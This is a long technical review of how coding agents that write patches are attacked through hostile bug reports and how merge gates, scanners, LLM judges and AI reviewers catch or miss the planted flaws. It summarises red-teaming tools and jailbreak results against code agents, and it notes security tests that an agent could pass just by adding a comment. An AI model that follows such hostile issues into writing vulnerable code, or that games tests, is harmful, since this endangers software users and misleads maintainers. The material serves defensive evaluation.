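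Trad and colleagues also examined 600 vulnerable patches that the judges missed despite having all three sources of information. They had GPT-5.4 sort the judges' explanations and checked a sample by hand. In 359 cases, the judge accepted the planted code as part of an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit sign of malicious intent and found none. A maintainer might therefore do better to ask a judge whether the patch makes the program less safe, which doesn't require guessing what the issue's author wanted. Trad and colleagues didn't test this.

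### What pattern rules catch and miss

A static analyser works best when dangerous code looks different from ordinary code. Few programs need to pass text to the operating system as a command, or rebuild stored objects in a way that can run code hidden inside them, so a rule can flag the functions that do these things without raising many false alarms. On SWEADV, Semgrep did best on these two weaknesses, command execution and unsafe deserialization.

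Path traversal is harder to detect because almost every program opens files. On the report server, patches A and B both open the requested file, but only patch A checks the folder first, so a rule that flagged every opened file would flag both. To tell them apart, an analyser has to follow the file name from the request to where the program opens the file, and identify which checks along the way make it safe. Some analysers can follow data like this, but they need information about which inputs an attacker controls and which checks are adequate in that project.

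Semgrep was also weak on denial of service, where an attacker makes a program use so much time or memory that it stops responding. A loop or text search that is harmless with short inputs may overwhelm the program with long ones, and the code often doesn't show how long the inputs can be. Semgrep's results on weak hashing were in between. A rule can easily find an outdated hash function, but using one is fine for detecting accidental changes to a file and unsafe for storing passwords.

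Pattern rules have particular trouble detecting missing code. In DryRun's applications, every agent wrote a component to limit how many requests a user could send, but none connected it to the application. A rule that checks whether such a component exists would not report a flaw.

The judges were better than the analysers at detecting path traversal and denial of service, but worse at detecting command execution and deserialization flaws, even though they could see the analysers' warnings. They apparently dismissed some correct warnings. Blocking a patch when either the analyser or the judge flags it would avoid this, and would have added very few false alarms on these patches.

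Agents' own mistakes follow a similar pattern. In tests by Wu, Ge and colleagues, agents did best when the defence was a local check.

| Type of weakness | Tasks with working and secure code, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24.3% |
| Injection | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | 19.0% |
| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 14.6% |
| Requests to internal servers | 2.4% |
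| Information exposure | 0.7% |

A bounds check is part of writing a function well, but deciding which data to withhold or which servers a program may contact requires knowing how people will use the program and who might attack it. The reminder to write secure code hardly helped with the last two rows of the table. Static analysers also lack this information about use and attackers, so the flaws that agents introduce most often on these tasks are among the hardest for pattern rules to find.

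### When hostile issues are rare

SWEADV appears to have five hostile issues for every benign one. In a real project, only one issue in a thousand might be hostile, or far fewer, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

Suppose one issue in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 80% of hostile issues but wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. Out of 100,000 issues, 100 are hostile and 99,900 are benign.

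| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are right, or about 1.6%. A maintainer would have to investigate about 63 alarms to find one attack and would probably stop reading them long before that. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

dr / (dr + f(1 − r)),

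where r is the share of issues that are hostile, d is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the share of benign issues that it wrongly flags. With five hostile issues for every benign one, as in SWEADV, the same detector would be right in 98.8% of its alarms.

Accuracy is also misleading here. The detector classifies 95.0% of the 100,000 issues correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9% correctly.

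When attacks are this rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more attacks. Even if the detector caught every hostile issue, only 2.0% of its alarms would be correct. For half its alarms to be correct while it still caught 80% of hostile issues, it could flag no more than about one benign issue in 1,250. SWEADV is too small to show whether any detector meets that standard, because a detector with no false alarms on the 150 original issues could still have a true false-alarm rate of 2%.

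Alarms from a check for vulnerable patches are more likely to be right than alarms from a check for hostile issues, because agents also write vulnerable patches by accident. If 1% of patches were vulnerable for any reason, a detector with the same error rates would be right in about 14% of its alarms, or one in seven. A project could perhaps manage that if it had a quick way to confirm the alarms.

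### Confirming an alarm

The most convincing way to confirm an alarm is to write an exploit and run it. For example, if a request for a file outside the reports folder returns that file, the flaw is almost certainly real.

In a marketing report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (2026), the security company Theori describes scanning 28 applications with the automated security testing product it sells. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had written 27 of them from scratch, and the other was an existing web forum that an AI system had rewritten.

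| Stage | Findings left |
|---|---|
| Raw detections | 8,827 |
| After merging duplicates | 513 |
| After confirmation | 434 |

Merging duplicates removed 94% of the detections, and confirmation removed 79 of the remaining findings, or about 15%. The initial number of detections was therefore about twenty times the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. On average, a scan took about 30 minutes per application and validation took another 10, so scanning and validating all 28 applications would take roughly 19 hours. Theori says one researcher did the whole study in a week.

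It isn't clear whether Theori confirmed the 434 findings with exploits. According to the method section, the company proved them with proof-of-concept exploits, but according to the caveats section, they are "not exploit-proven" and reviewers checked them against the source code without running live exploits. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* repeats the claim about exploits without the caveat. If the caveat is right, the 10 minutes covers a careful reading of the code, and running a real exploit for every finding could take much longer.

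The confirmed findings fit the pattern in the benchmarks. The largest group, 21%, were ways to exhaust a server's resources, and 20% were failures to check what a user is allowed to do. Classic injection flaws were less common than Theori had expected. Theori's chief technology officer, Andrew Wesie, told Help Net Security that models handle well-documented weaknesses better partly because these take less context to recognise. However, more than half of the findings came from the single rewritten forum, and there were no human-written applications for comparison.

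### When an exploit fails

A failed exploit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The exploits in SecureVibeBench miss any mistake that the original developer didn't make. They can also miss the intended flaw if the agent writes it differently, as can the triggers for SWExploit. For example, a patch to the report server might reject one way of writing a path outside the folder but accept another.

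An exploit can also fail because the program doesn't work. Wu, Ge and colleagues point out that an agent that writes no code passes every security test, so they count only tasks that pass both the functional and the security tests. They also checked first that each attack succeeded on a vulnerable version of the program and failed on a fixed one.

The researchers rewrote the security tests they had inherited, because many of those looked for particular text in the source code instead of running an attack. An agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comment. To make sure the new tests couldn't be fooled this way, they pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and checked that the tests still failed.

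How much a failed exploit should reassure a maintainer depends on how good the tester is. Suppose a patch has a 50% chance of being vulnerable, and the tester can write a working exploit for 60% of real flaws. If the tester tries and fails, the chance that the patch is vulnerable falls to

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If the tester succeeded on 95% of real flaws, it would fall to about 5%. Testers can estimate their own success rate by trying to exploit patches with known vulnerabilities, but the estimate applies only to similar flaws. A tester who is good at crashing C programs may still miss a web page that shows one customer another customer's orders.

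## What do merge checks add after the tests pass?

After a patch passes the tests, a project's other merge checks decide whether it enters the main branch. Some run automatically, and others require a person to read the code. Maintainers reject many of these patches when they read them, but there is much less evidence on how often they notice a vulnerability.

### The usual gates

On GitHub, administrators choose which checks a pull request must clear before anyone can merge it. The common ones look at quite different things.

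| Gate | What it can observe | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Whether the program compiles or installs | Whether it does the right thing |
| Full test run | Results for the inputs in the project's tests | Results for any other input |
| Linter (a program that checks style and common slips) | How the code is written | What the code is supposed to do |
| Security scan | Code that matches a known dangerous pattern | A missing safeguard that no rule covers |
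| Required approval | That someone with the right permissions approved | How carefully they read the patch |
| Automatic merging | That the other gates have passed | Anything about the patch itself |

Patches A, B and C for the report server would all build and pass the tests, and probably a linter too. A reviewer should reject patch C on sight because of the file name in the code. Patch B is harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice that the patch removed a check and work out why the check was there.

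A green tick also doesn't always mean that a required check ran and succeeded. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a status of "skipped" or "neutral" counts as a pass. Any person or program with write access can set a required check's status, unless an administrator names one app as its only valid source. Approvals stay in place after new commits unless the project is set to dismiss them, and administrators are exempt from the rules by default. These settings are worth checking before testing any of the tools.

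Security scans may not block a patch that makes existing code unsafe. An administrator can block merges when a scanner raises an alert above a chosen severity. But according to GitHub's *Code scanning merge protection*, which covers an older version of its server product, an alert blocks a merge only if every line it points to is in the pull request's changes. If a variant of patch B only deleted the folder check, the line that opens the file would be unchanged, so an alert on that line might not block the merge.

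Some organisations require much more than the defaults. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Code Scanning Policy* bars developers from merging until they deal with any new flaw that the scanner rates high or critical. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* require a scan and at least one approval, which lapses when someone adds new commits. A project can also require approvals from a particular team for particular files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of two security reviews for any change to authentication code. The report server's owners could use such a rule to protect the function that opens files.

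GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* describes a setting that merges a pull request as soon as it meets every requirement. Someone with write access has to turn this on for the pull request, but after that nobody has to look at the patch again. If the project requires tests but no approval, passing the tests is enough for the patch to be merged. Chen and colleagues assumed this kind of project for SWExploit.

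### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that pass

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The main analysis covers the 265 that passed the benchmark's tests.

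The maintainers worked on private GitHub copies of their projects, and METR didn't tell them where each patch came from. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

As a control, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they probably disagreed with the original decisions mostly over details.

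To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment. The published figures give a slightly lower rate of 45%. The five models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts (265 out of 475), and the merge rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 37% of the passing patches, which the adjustment (dividing by 0.68) raises to 55%.

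This 45% is less certain than it looks because it depends on the 68% acceptance rate, which comes from only 47 human patches. METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in that rate. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which puts the adjusted share of rejected patches between 31% and 53%.

The adjustment also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Let g be the share of passing patches that deserve to be merged, and m the share of bad ones that maintainers accept by mistake. If maintainers treat good AI patches like the human ones, then

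accepted share = 0.68g + m(1 − g).

Raising m from 0 to 10% lowers g from 55% to 47%. METR couldn't measure m for patches that pass the tests, because the study included none that the researchers already knew to be bad. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and METR found a valid patch among them for only one of the 27 issues. But bad patches that pass the tests are presumably harder to spot.

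The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the bug, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to fix the bug. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. Security wasn't a separate category, so we can't tell whether these maintainers would have noticed the missing check in patch B.

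The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's large gap could come from one strict reviewer.

METR doesn't claim that the agents can't write mergeable patches. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. Better prompting might also fix many of the style problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the tasks were small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average.

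It is unclear whether newer models are closing the gap. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the leading model of each period is included, the difference is 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months.

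### Newer models and real pull requests

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. METR (2025) made a similar comparison earlier, but with one model, 18 issues and its own staff as reviewers.

The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the tasks and grading rules (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some rules are hard requirements, and a patch that breaks one scores zero. The other rules only raise or lower a patch's score.

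In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. A test of the program's output can't detect this, because the user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place. Using the function for the whole message was a hard requirement, so Claude's patch failed.

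In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which has larger tasks and stricter rules, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that meets every hard requirement can still lose marks for quality. The share of patches that met every hard requirement must therefore be at least as high as the score. Lu and colleagues also describe grading by tests, scripts and a language model that apply the maintainers' rules, which is not the same as a maintainer reading each patch.

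Pull requests on live projects are more realistic, but whether they are merged can depend on many things besides quality. Based on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes that the outcome alone isn't enough to judge the agent. A project may reject a good patch for workflow reasons, or merge a patch only after a person has repaired it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites one study in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review. In another, projects merged most of the pull requests from Anthropic's Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision. A third study covered 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that a merge is weak evidence of code quality afterward.

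Faults can also be found after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracks 6,774 merged agent pull requests and finds that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human merges in the same repositories. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of tasks people give agents. Fixes may also be quicker to get when an agent can write them, and the same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agent merges.

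When merged, the pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the others. Within a repository, the number of commits distinguished them most clearly. A maintainer who reads only suspicious-looking pull requests will therefore probably miss many of the faulty ones.

### Checking an agent's tests and the size of its patch

Projects could adopt two of FrontierCode's automatic checks. One runs the agent's new tests on the old code and requires them to fail, which removes tests that would pass whatever the patch did. Patch C could still pass this check with a test that requests "March summary.pdf", because the old code crashes on that name. The other check limits which files a patch may touch and how much it may change. This would stop a patch that adds a vulnerable helper function to an unrelated file, but probably not one that adds a few lines next to the repaired function.

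Removing unneeded edits automatically is much harder. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 agent patches. The paper tests a method that undoes each edit in turn and leaves it out if the same number of tests, including the agent's own, still pass. In a simulation, this removed about 70% of the unneeded edits, but more than 40% of what it removed was needed, because test results can't distinguish a pointless line from a safeguard that no test covers.

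### Measuring a gate with planted patches

The most direct way to measure a gate is to send it patches whose quality the tester already knows.

1. The tester collects bad patches that pass the build and the tests, and confirms each flaw with an exploit or a new test that fails.
2. They collect good patches for similar bugs, with about the same length and style. If all the bad patches were longer, a reviewer could do well by rejecting long patches.
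3. They remove anything that reveals who wrote each patch, then mix the patches in random order.
4. They run the gate as usual on a private copy of the project, so that no bad patch can reach users.
5. They record every decision, the reason for it and the time it took.

This gives two rates:

miss rate = bad patches accepted / all bad patches,

false-alarm rate = good patches rejected / all good patches.

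A tester needs to know both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a gate that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. METR's 47 human-written patches provide an estimate of the maintainers' false-alarm rate, which was 32% if all the patches were good. But some may not have been good by today's standards, and the maintainers may have recognised a few of them.

Each maintainer saw several models' patches for the same issue, so METR also had to prevent reviewers from learning as they went. It sent the patches in waves, with each issue appearing at most once per wave, and found no sign that verdicts became harsher or more lenient in later waves.

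Lu and colleagues test FrontierCode's grading rules with planted solutions. Each task's creator plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a wrong solution, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the rules reject it. A project could test its own scanner or AI reviewer the same way.

With human reviewers, the reason for a rejection matters. If a reviewer rejects patch B for a bad variable name, the agent will change the name and resubmit the patch, still without the folder check. The gate has delayed the vulnerability without detecting it, so the tester should count such cases separately.

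Reviewers will also read more carefully if they expect half of the patches to be bad. Planting a few bad patches among several weeks of ordinary work would give a more realistic miss rate. But this takes longer, and the reviewers have to agree in advance to be tested at some point.

### How many bad patches get past two gates?

Suppose a tester plants 50 bad patches that pass the tests. A security scanner misses 35 of them, and a reviewer misses 25. If the two gates' misses were independent, the expected number to escape both would be

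50 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 17.5.

But the true number could be anywhere from 10 to 25.

| | Both catch | Only the scanner catches | Only the reviewer catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least overlap | 0 | 15 | 25 | **10** |
| Independence | 7.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | **17.5** |
| Most overlap | 15 | 0 | 10 | **25** |

If one gate misses s of n bad patches and the other misses r of the same n, the number that get past both gates is at least s + r − n (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and r.

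The result depends on whether the two gates tend to catch the same flaws. If both the scanner and the reviewer flag calls to dangerous functions but not missing checks, close to 25 patches will escape and the scanner will add almost nothing. If the reviewer is good at finding flaws the scanner has no rule for, the number will be closer to 10. The tester can find out by recording which patches each gate missed, not just how many.

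Even the upper limit of 25 assumes that the reviewer works the same way with and without the scanner. A reviewer who sees a clean scan may read the patch less carefully and miss more than 25, so it is best to test the gates together, in the order the project uses them, as well as separately.

Adding a gate can also stop more good patches. If the scanner flags 5% of good patches and the reviewer rejects 32%, together they will stop between 32% and 37%. A maintainer has to weigh the extra good patches the scanner stops against the extra bad patches it catches.

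### AI reviewers

GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can now give an approval that counts towards a merge, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (September 2026). The feature is in public preview. By default, Copilot only leaves comments, but administrators can allow it to approve pull requests and can restrict this to certain files. GitHub treats Copilot's approval like a teammate's, and new commits cancel it.

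A project that requires one approval and uses automatic merging could merge a patch that nobody has read. An agent would write the patch, Copilot would approve it, and GitHub would merge it once the tests passed. Someone would still have to turn on automatic merging, but they could do that without opening the patch. Requiring approval from a named team of people would prevent this.

When Copilot writes a patch, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who asked for it, so another reviewer has to approve the patch. A project that allows AI approvals should check whether Copilot can be that reviewer.

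Whether an AI approval should count depends on the reviewer's miss and false-alarm rates. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from Trad and colleagues, who tested LLM judges on hostile issues. The judges missed many vulnerable patches but rarely flagged clean ones. They only looked for unsafe patches, while a general AI reviewer also comments on style and ordinary bugs, so its rates could be quite different.

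Benchmarks of AI review don't necessarily measure these rates. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), for instance, compares AI reviews with human feedback on pull requests. An AI reviewer that reproduced every human comment would do very well but miss every flaw the human reviewers missed.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote the patch, especially if both run on the same model. It shouldn't miss all of them, because the agents that Sun and colleagues tested often recognised flaws in their own code when asked about bugs. Attackers can also target automated reviewers directly.

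The position paper *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers. It presents SWE-bench as the most direct evidence of what agents can do, with scores rising from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. These scores are weak evidence about reviewing, because they show that agents became much better at writing patches that pass tests, and METR's maintainers rejected many such patches.

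A better argument for AI reviewers is that many pull requests would otherwise get no review. An AI reviewer that caught half of the bad patches would be a big improvement for a project that now merges on tests alone, if it didn't raise too many false alarms. A project with careful human reviewers should be more cautious. It can use the AI reviewer's comments but still require a person's approval, and it can plant flawed patches to find out which flaws the AI and human reviewers each miss.

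## Which testing methods from other fields fail here, and why?

Researchers test patch-writing agents with many methods they first used to attack image classifiers and chatbots. Some work well on bug fixes, but others measure qualities that have little to do with whether a patch is safe to merge, such as how offensive an issue sounds.

### What an attack on a patch has to achieve

An attack on a chatbot usually succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer to a request it should have refused. A hostile issue succeeds only if the resulting patch meets four conditions at once:

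1. It applies cleanly to the repository.
2. It fixes the reported bug, so the FAIL_TO_PASS tests pass.
3. It preserves old behaviour, so the PASS_TO_PASS tests still pass.
4. It contains the intended flaw, in code that the running program can reach.

A real attacker also needs some way to supply the input that triggers the flaw.

Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of meeting each of the four conditions. If the conditions were independent, it would meet all of them only 41% of the time. The conditions usually aren't independent, because text that pushes hard for the flaw can distract the agent from the bug.

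Chatbot tests look for refusals and harmful wording, but neither is among the conditions. An issue that asks the report server's maintainers to simplify how the program builds file paths could lead to patch B, even though it contains nothing rude or illegal and gives the agent little reason to refuse.

### Filters that read the wording

Chen and colleagues tried several chatbot defences on the issues from SWExploit. One was Detoxify, a model that scores text for abuse such as insults and threats. They gave it equal numbers of hostile and genuine issues. Its F1 score, which would be 1 for a perfect filter, was 0.00 on the issues for all five models in mini-SWE-agent. It caught practically none of the hostile issues because they contained no abuse. Its accuracy was 50% to 52%, about what it would get by flagging nothing.

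A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of n words, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i after reading the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Some chatbot attacks add strings of characters that look like gibberish, which have a very high perplexity, so this filter can catch them.

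Chen and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to score how predictable each issue's text was. They compared the share of hostile issues caught with the share of genuine issues wrongly flagged across all possible thresholds, and the filter did worse than random guessing. The hostile issues tended to be more predictable than the genuine ones because a language model had rewritten them into smooth prose. A reversed filter that flagged smooth text would beat guessing on these issues, but it would also flag bug reports that honest users had tidied up with a language model.

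The third defence had a language model rephrase each issue before the agent read it. This can disrupt an attack that depends on exact characters, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, including the attacker's request. With rephrasing, the share of passing patches that contained the vulnerability fell from 80% to 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 74% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Drops this small could be chance, since each figure comes from roughly 120 passing patches. The agents also fixed slightly fewer bugs after the rephrasing.

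Comparing an issue with its original wouldn't expose the attack either. Chen and colleagues turned the genuine and hostile versions of each issue into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was above 0.93 in every setting. They reasonably treat this as evidence that the hostile issues preserve the bug report, but it also shows that a request for a vulnerability barely lowers the score.

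Filters designed for attacks on language models do better than an abuse detector, but they still miss too many hostile bug reports. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 such reports for *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* and tested several filters on them, including versions of LlamaGuard and PromptGuard. The best filter blocked 47%.

One of these reports shows why the wording reveals so little about the writer's intent. It says that a security fix in Django rejects legitimate web pages and asks for the fix to be removed. It names the vulnerability that the fix had closed and lists the lines to delete. LlamaGuard 4 classified the report as harmless, and SWE-agent removed the protection. Neither GitHub Copilot's review nor the static analyser CodeQL flagged the patch. Security fixes do sometimes break legitimate uses, so an honest user could have written much the same report,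 and a reviewer has to know what the lines do to judge the request.

A language model that looks for suspicious requests can catch more, but its accuracy depends on who wrote the issues. Given a list of warning signs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly classified 98.5% of the issues in Trad and colleagues' rebuilt version of SWExploit, but only 66.0% of their own SWEADV issues. A developer who tested the filter only on the rebuilt set would have concluded that it was nearly always right.

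### Jailbreaks and red-teaming for code

Red-teaming tools for code generation look for risky code rather than harmful wording. This is closer to what a patch tester needs, but the tools don't require the model to fix a bug at the same time.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) built *RedCodeAgent*, an agent that attacks other agents. The tester gives it a goal, such as making the target delete a sensitive file. RedCodeAgent searches its memory for the three most similar successful attacks, preferring short ones. It can send a request to the target directly or first rewrite it with one of five tools. Four of the tools are standard jailbreak methods, which try to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The fifth suggests different code that does the same thing, because a target may refuse to use one deletion function but accept another.

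The target's code runs in a container, and a script checks the outcome, for example by looking for the file. RedCodeAgent uses the result to plan its next attempt and can take up to 35 steps. The table gives its results on 810 test cases against OpenCodeInterpreter, an agent that writes and runs code. The last column is the remainder after subtracting successes and refusals.

| Method | Attack succeeded | Target refused | Target tried but failed |
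|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 55.5% | 14.7% | 29.8% |
| GCG | 54.7% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Advprompter | 46.4% | 14.6% | 39.0% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% | 32.6% | 26.3% |
| AutoDAN | 29.3% | 27.7% | 43.1% |
| RedCodeAgent | 72.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% |

All four jailbreak methods did worse than simply asking. With Advprompter, the clearest case, the target refused about as often, but more of its attempts failed. Microsoft Research's *RedCodeAgent*, a shorter account of the project, gives the likely reason that jailbreak methods are designed to avoid a refusal but don't ensure that the agent then writes and runs working code. A patch has to do even more, so we expect these methods to do even worse on bug fixes.

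Jailbreaks did help where refusal was the main obstacle. When Guo and colleagues asked OpenCodeInterpreter to write malware, it refused 90% of plain requests, and GCG raised the success rate from 9% to 36%. The benchmark was also easier to satisfy because a language model judged the code, rather than a script that checked what the code did. A hostile issue gives the agent much less to refuse, so a jailbreak adds little.

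RedCodeAgent's lead over the jailbreak methods comes partly from having more tries, which could explain much of the difference on some tasks. Guo and colleagues let the older methods retry up to three times on two types of task and report no significant improvement. But on one of the two, retries raised GCG's success rate from 33% to 70%, compared with 93% for RedCodeAgent.

In *REDCODER*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025) spread an attack over a conversation of up to five turns. They had one language model attack another repeatedly, and a third compare failed conversations with successful ones to work out what had changed. They then trained a smaller model on the successful conversations. During an attack, the trained model looks up a tactic that worked in a similar exchange before writing each message.

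RedCoder was tested on 170 coding tasks and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Amazon CodeGuru, a static analyser, found a vulnerability in 39% to 65% of the RedCoder conversations, compared with 9% to 24% for a single plain request. Four chatbot attack methods again did badly, producing vulnerable code less often than the plain request in 14 of 16 comparisons.

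Mo and colleagues attribute this failure to what the older methods optimise for. GCG and AutoDAN search for text that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, and the two multi-turn methods rely on a language model to rate whether the answer is harmful. Neither criterion tests whether the code contains a recognised weakness.

RedCoder doesn't fit the bug-fixing setting very well. It counts an attack as a success if any answer in the conversation contains flawed code, even if that code doesn't work or belong to a program. Some of the tasks also ask for something inherently risky, such as a function that runs a user's text as a system command. The attack also needs a conversation, which an issue author usually can't have with the agent. The agent reads one document and may then take dozens of steps. The attack would fit better on a project where the agent also answers comments on its pull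 requests.

RedCoder found that a filter that checked one exchange at a time had almost no effect on its attack, and this result applies to any setting with several messages. When the filter read the whole conversation, the rate of vulnerable code fell from 61% to 25% for CodeGemma, but only from 65% to 55% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Mo and colleagues had trained that filter on conversations from their own attack process, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attacker.

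### Adapting two of these attacks to bug fixes

To compare RedCodeAgent with SWExploit, Chen and colleagues adapted it to real bugs by replacing its usual requests with genuine issues and requiring the patch to compile and pass the regression tests. They also adapted the method from Przymus and colleagues, which Chen's team calls BugInject, by having a language model add a request for vulnerable code to each genuine issue. The table gives the ranges across 12 pairings of model and scaffold.

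| Attack | Patches that pass the tests | Patches with the vulnerability | Passing patches with the vulnerability | Passing patches on which the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11–53% | – | – | – |
| Adapted BugInject | 6–44% | 1–7% | 1–7% | 0% |
| Adapted RedCodeAgent | 1–30% | 0–7% | 1–20% | 0% |

Both adapted attacks interfered with the repair, RedCodeAgent more than the other. With Claude 4.0 Sonnet in SWE-agent, the share of patches that passed fell from 46% to 1%. Chen and colleagues explain that the rewritten issues made the bug harder to understand. Most of the vulnerable functions were also dead code.

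BugInject's results depend heavily on how the researchers define success. Przymus and colleagues found that 90% of their reports led to the patch the attacker wanted. But the patch didn't have to fix a genuine bug, and some of those reports only wasted effort, for example by getting the agent to add a pointless file. Chen and colleagues required a reachable vulnerability, and their adapted version of BugInject rarely produced one. The reports, models and type of flaw also differed between the two studies, so the stricter definition can't account for the whole difference.

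The figures for the adapted RedCodeAgent may be unreliable. Its vulnerability rates in mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent are identical to two decimal places for all five models, although its test results differ. This could be a copying error. One entry also looks impossible, because 1% of 300 patches is two to four patches, allowing for rounding, and 8% of those would be less than one patch.

The larger problem is that a competing team adapted RedCodeAgent. Its designers might have replaced its jailbreak tools, filled its memory with successful bug-fix attacks and given it feedback about failed tests, and that version could do much better. The experiment is good evidence that RedCodeAgent with modest changes doesn't work on bug fixes, but weak evidence about how well its general design could work. After all, SWExploit also improves its attacks through repeated feedback.

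### Small changes to the input

In image recognition, an attacker looks for a tiny change δ to a picture x that changes the label f gives it:

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and the limit ε is small enough that people still see the same picture. The method relies on small changes not altering the meaning.

Small changes to a program often change what it does. For example, if a report server checks whether a requested file is outside the reports folder, removing the word "not" from that check could make the server refuse ordinary reports and serve files from outside the folder. Changing one bracket could stop the program from starting. Renaming a function throughout the project, however, might alter hundreds of lines without affecting what the program does. The size of an edit is therefore a poor measure of how much the program's behavior has changed.

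Researchers who attack code classifiers, which label a program as safe or vulnerable, can partly avoid this problem by making edits that don't change what the program does, such as renaming variables. They need only a wrong label. Making a patch-writing agent produce a wrong patch usually achieves nothing, because the tests will reject most wrong patches. The attacker needs one particular wrong patch, and changing a character in an issue doesn't direct the agent to write it.

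Xu, Li and colleagues make a similar point about prompts in *COMET*, a red-teaming system for code models. They say attackers of code models have fewer useful inputs partly because of the need for correct syntax and meaning. This is mainly an argument about how programs work, and an experiment with patch-writing agents could still reveal exceptions.

The idea works better if the tester limits changes in behaviour instead of changes in text, as in the experiments with renamed and reordered repositories. Those experiments are useful for measuring whether an agent is easily confused, but they don't show whether an attacker can plant a chosen flaw.

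### Grading a patch by its text

Some older measures score generated code by how closely it matches a reference solution. Suppose the maintainers' fix for the report server has 20 lines, two of which check the folder. A patch that copies the other 18 matches 90% of the fix but leaves the server open to attack. A correct patch written in a different style might match only 25%, so the measure would rank it far below the dangerous one.

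Having a person or a language model read the patch avoids this mistake but introduces others. Xu and colleagues point out that whether code is harmful depends on what it does and where it runs. Encryption and network scanning are normal in some developer tools and malicious in other programs. Some attacks also take several steps that each look harmless alone.

Running the program fixes this problem. *CWE-bench* (2026) does so to test agents that look for security flaws and fix them. The agent gets a repository and a description of the system and its threats, but no hint about what is wrong or where. Its patch passes only if it blocks the exploits and preserves the program's original functions. The same two checks would suit attacks on patch-writing agents, except that an attack succeeds if the functional tests pass and the exploit works.

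### What carries over

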